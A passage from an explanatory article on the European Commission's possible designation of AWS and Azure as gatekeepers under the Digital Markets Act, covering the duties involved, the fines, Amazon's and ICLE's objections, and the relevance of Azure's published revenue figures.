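- their AI tools and partnerships, which increasingly decide which cloud a customer chooses;
- their leading positions over many years.

This approach requires more judgment than counting users, which gives the companies more to dispute.

### What designation would require

Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after designation, so a decision in December 2026 would take full effect around June 2027. Gatekeepers must not favour their own products, and they must let rival services work with theirs and let customers take their data elsewhere. These duties could affect Azure significantly, because Microsoft sells both the cloud and much of the software that companies run on it.

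*Gatekeepers in the Cloud* builds its proposals around Article 6(6), which bans obstacles to switching between services, and calls their goal "cloud neutrality". It would use Articles 6(2) and 6(9) to govern how providers use and transfer data. Article 5(7) stops gatekeepers from forcing customers to use certain connected services, and the paper would apply it to the systems that control who can sign in to a company's cloud. It is unclear how much of this the Commission would accept, because it is still studying whether the existing duties work for cloud services.

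A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches. For Microsoft, 10% of fiscal 2026 revenue would be $33.2 billion. The limit is based on the whole company's revenue, so a smaller published figure for Azure wouldn't reduce it.

Amazon objects that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates switching between cloud providers. It also warns that designation could discourage investment and innovation in Europe, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. The claim about investment is hard to test, and Amazon has an obvious interest in making it. The overlap with the Data Act is a more serious objection, since the Commission would need to show what the DMA adds. Microsoft said when the case opened that it was prepared to support the inquiry.

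The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, makes a similar argument about proportionality. It notes that the United Kingdom examined the same companies "on a fuller record" and chose voluntary commitments instead. It fears that "gatekeeper" will come to mean little more than "big". The British choice reasonably supports trying lighter remedies first, but it doesn't show that they will work.

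### Whether the Azure figure matters to the case

The Commission reached its preliminary view, including that Azure had "achieved significant turnover", ten weeks before Microsoft published a quarterly figure. An annual total of more than $75 billion had been public since July 2025, before the investigation began. Both facts count against The Next Web's suggestion in September that the lack of a revenue figure had made it difficult for the Commission to prove Azure's position.

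Article 21 of the DMA lets the Commission require companies to hand over information, including confidential figures, so it doesn't have to rely on published accounts. It could ask for Azure's EU revenue, which is what matters for the case and which Microsoft doesn't publish. The $33.2 billion is a worldwide figure, and no published regional split would let an outsider work out the European part. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority completed its own cloud investigation in 2025, when Microsoft was still publishing only a growth rate for Azure each quarter.

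The Commission decides which services a designation covers and doesn't have to follow Microsoft's accounts, so the narrower definition of Azure doesn't settle the scope of the case either. The Commission might still treat GitHub as part of Azure, even though Microsoft reports it on another line.

The published figures may be most useful to people outside the case, such as customers and smaller competitors, who can't demand confidential data. Amazon and Microsoft could also use them to argue that their position isn't entrenched, since AWS and Azure together fell from 78% to 72% of the three largest providers' combined revenue in a year. The Commission could reply that the total is global and includes Google Workspace, and that Google's success in winning new customers doesn't help those who find it hard to leave AWS or Azure.
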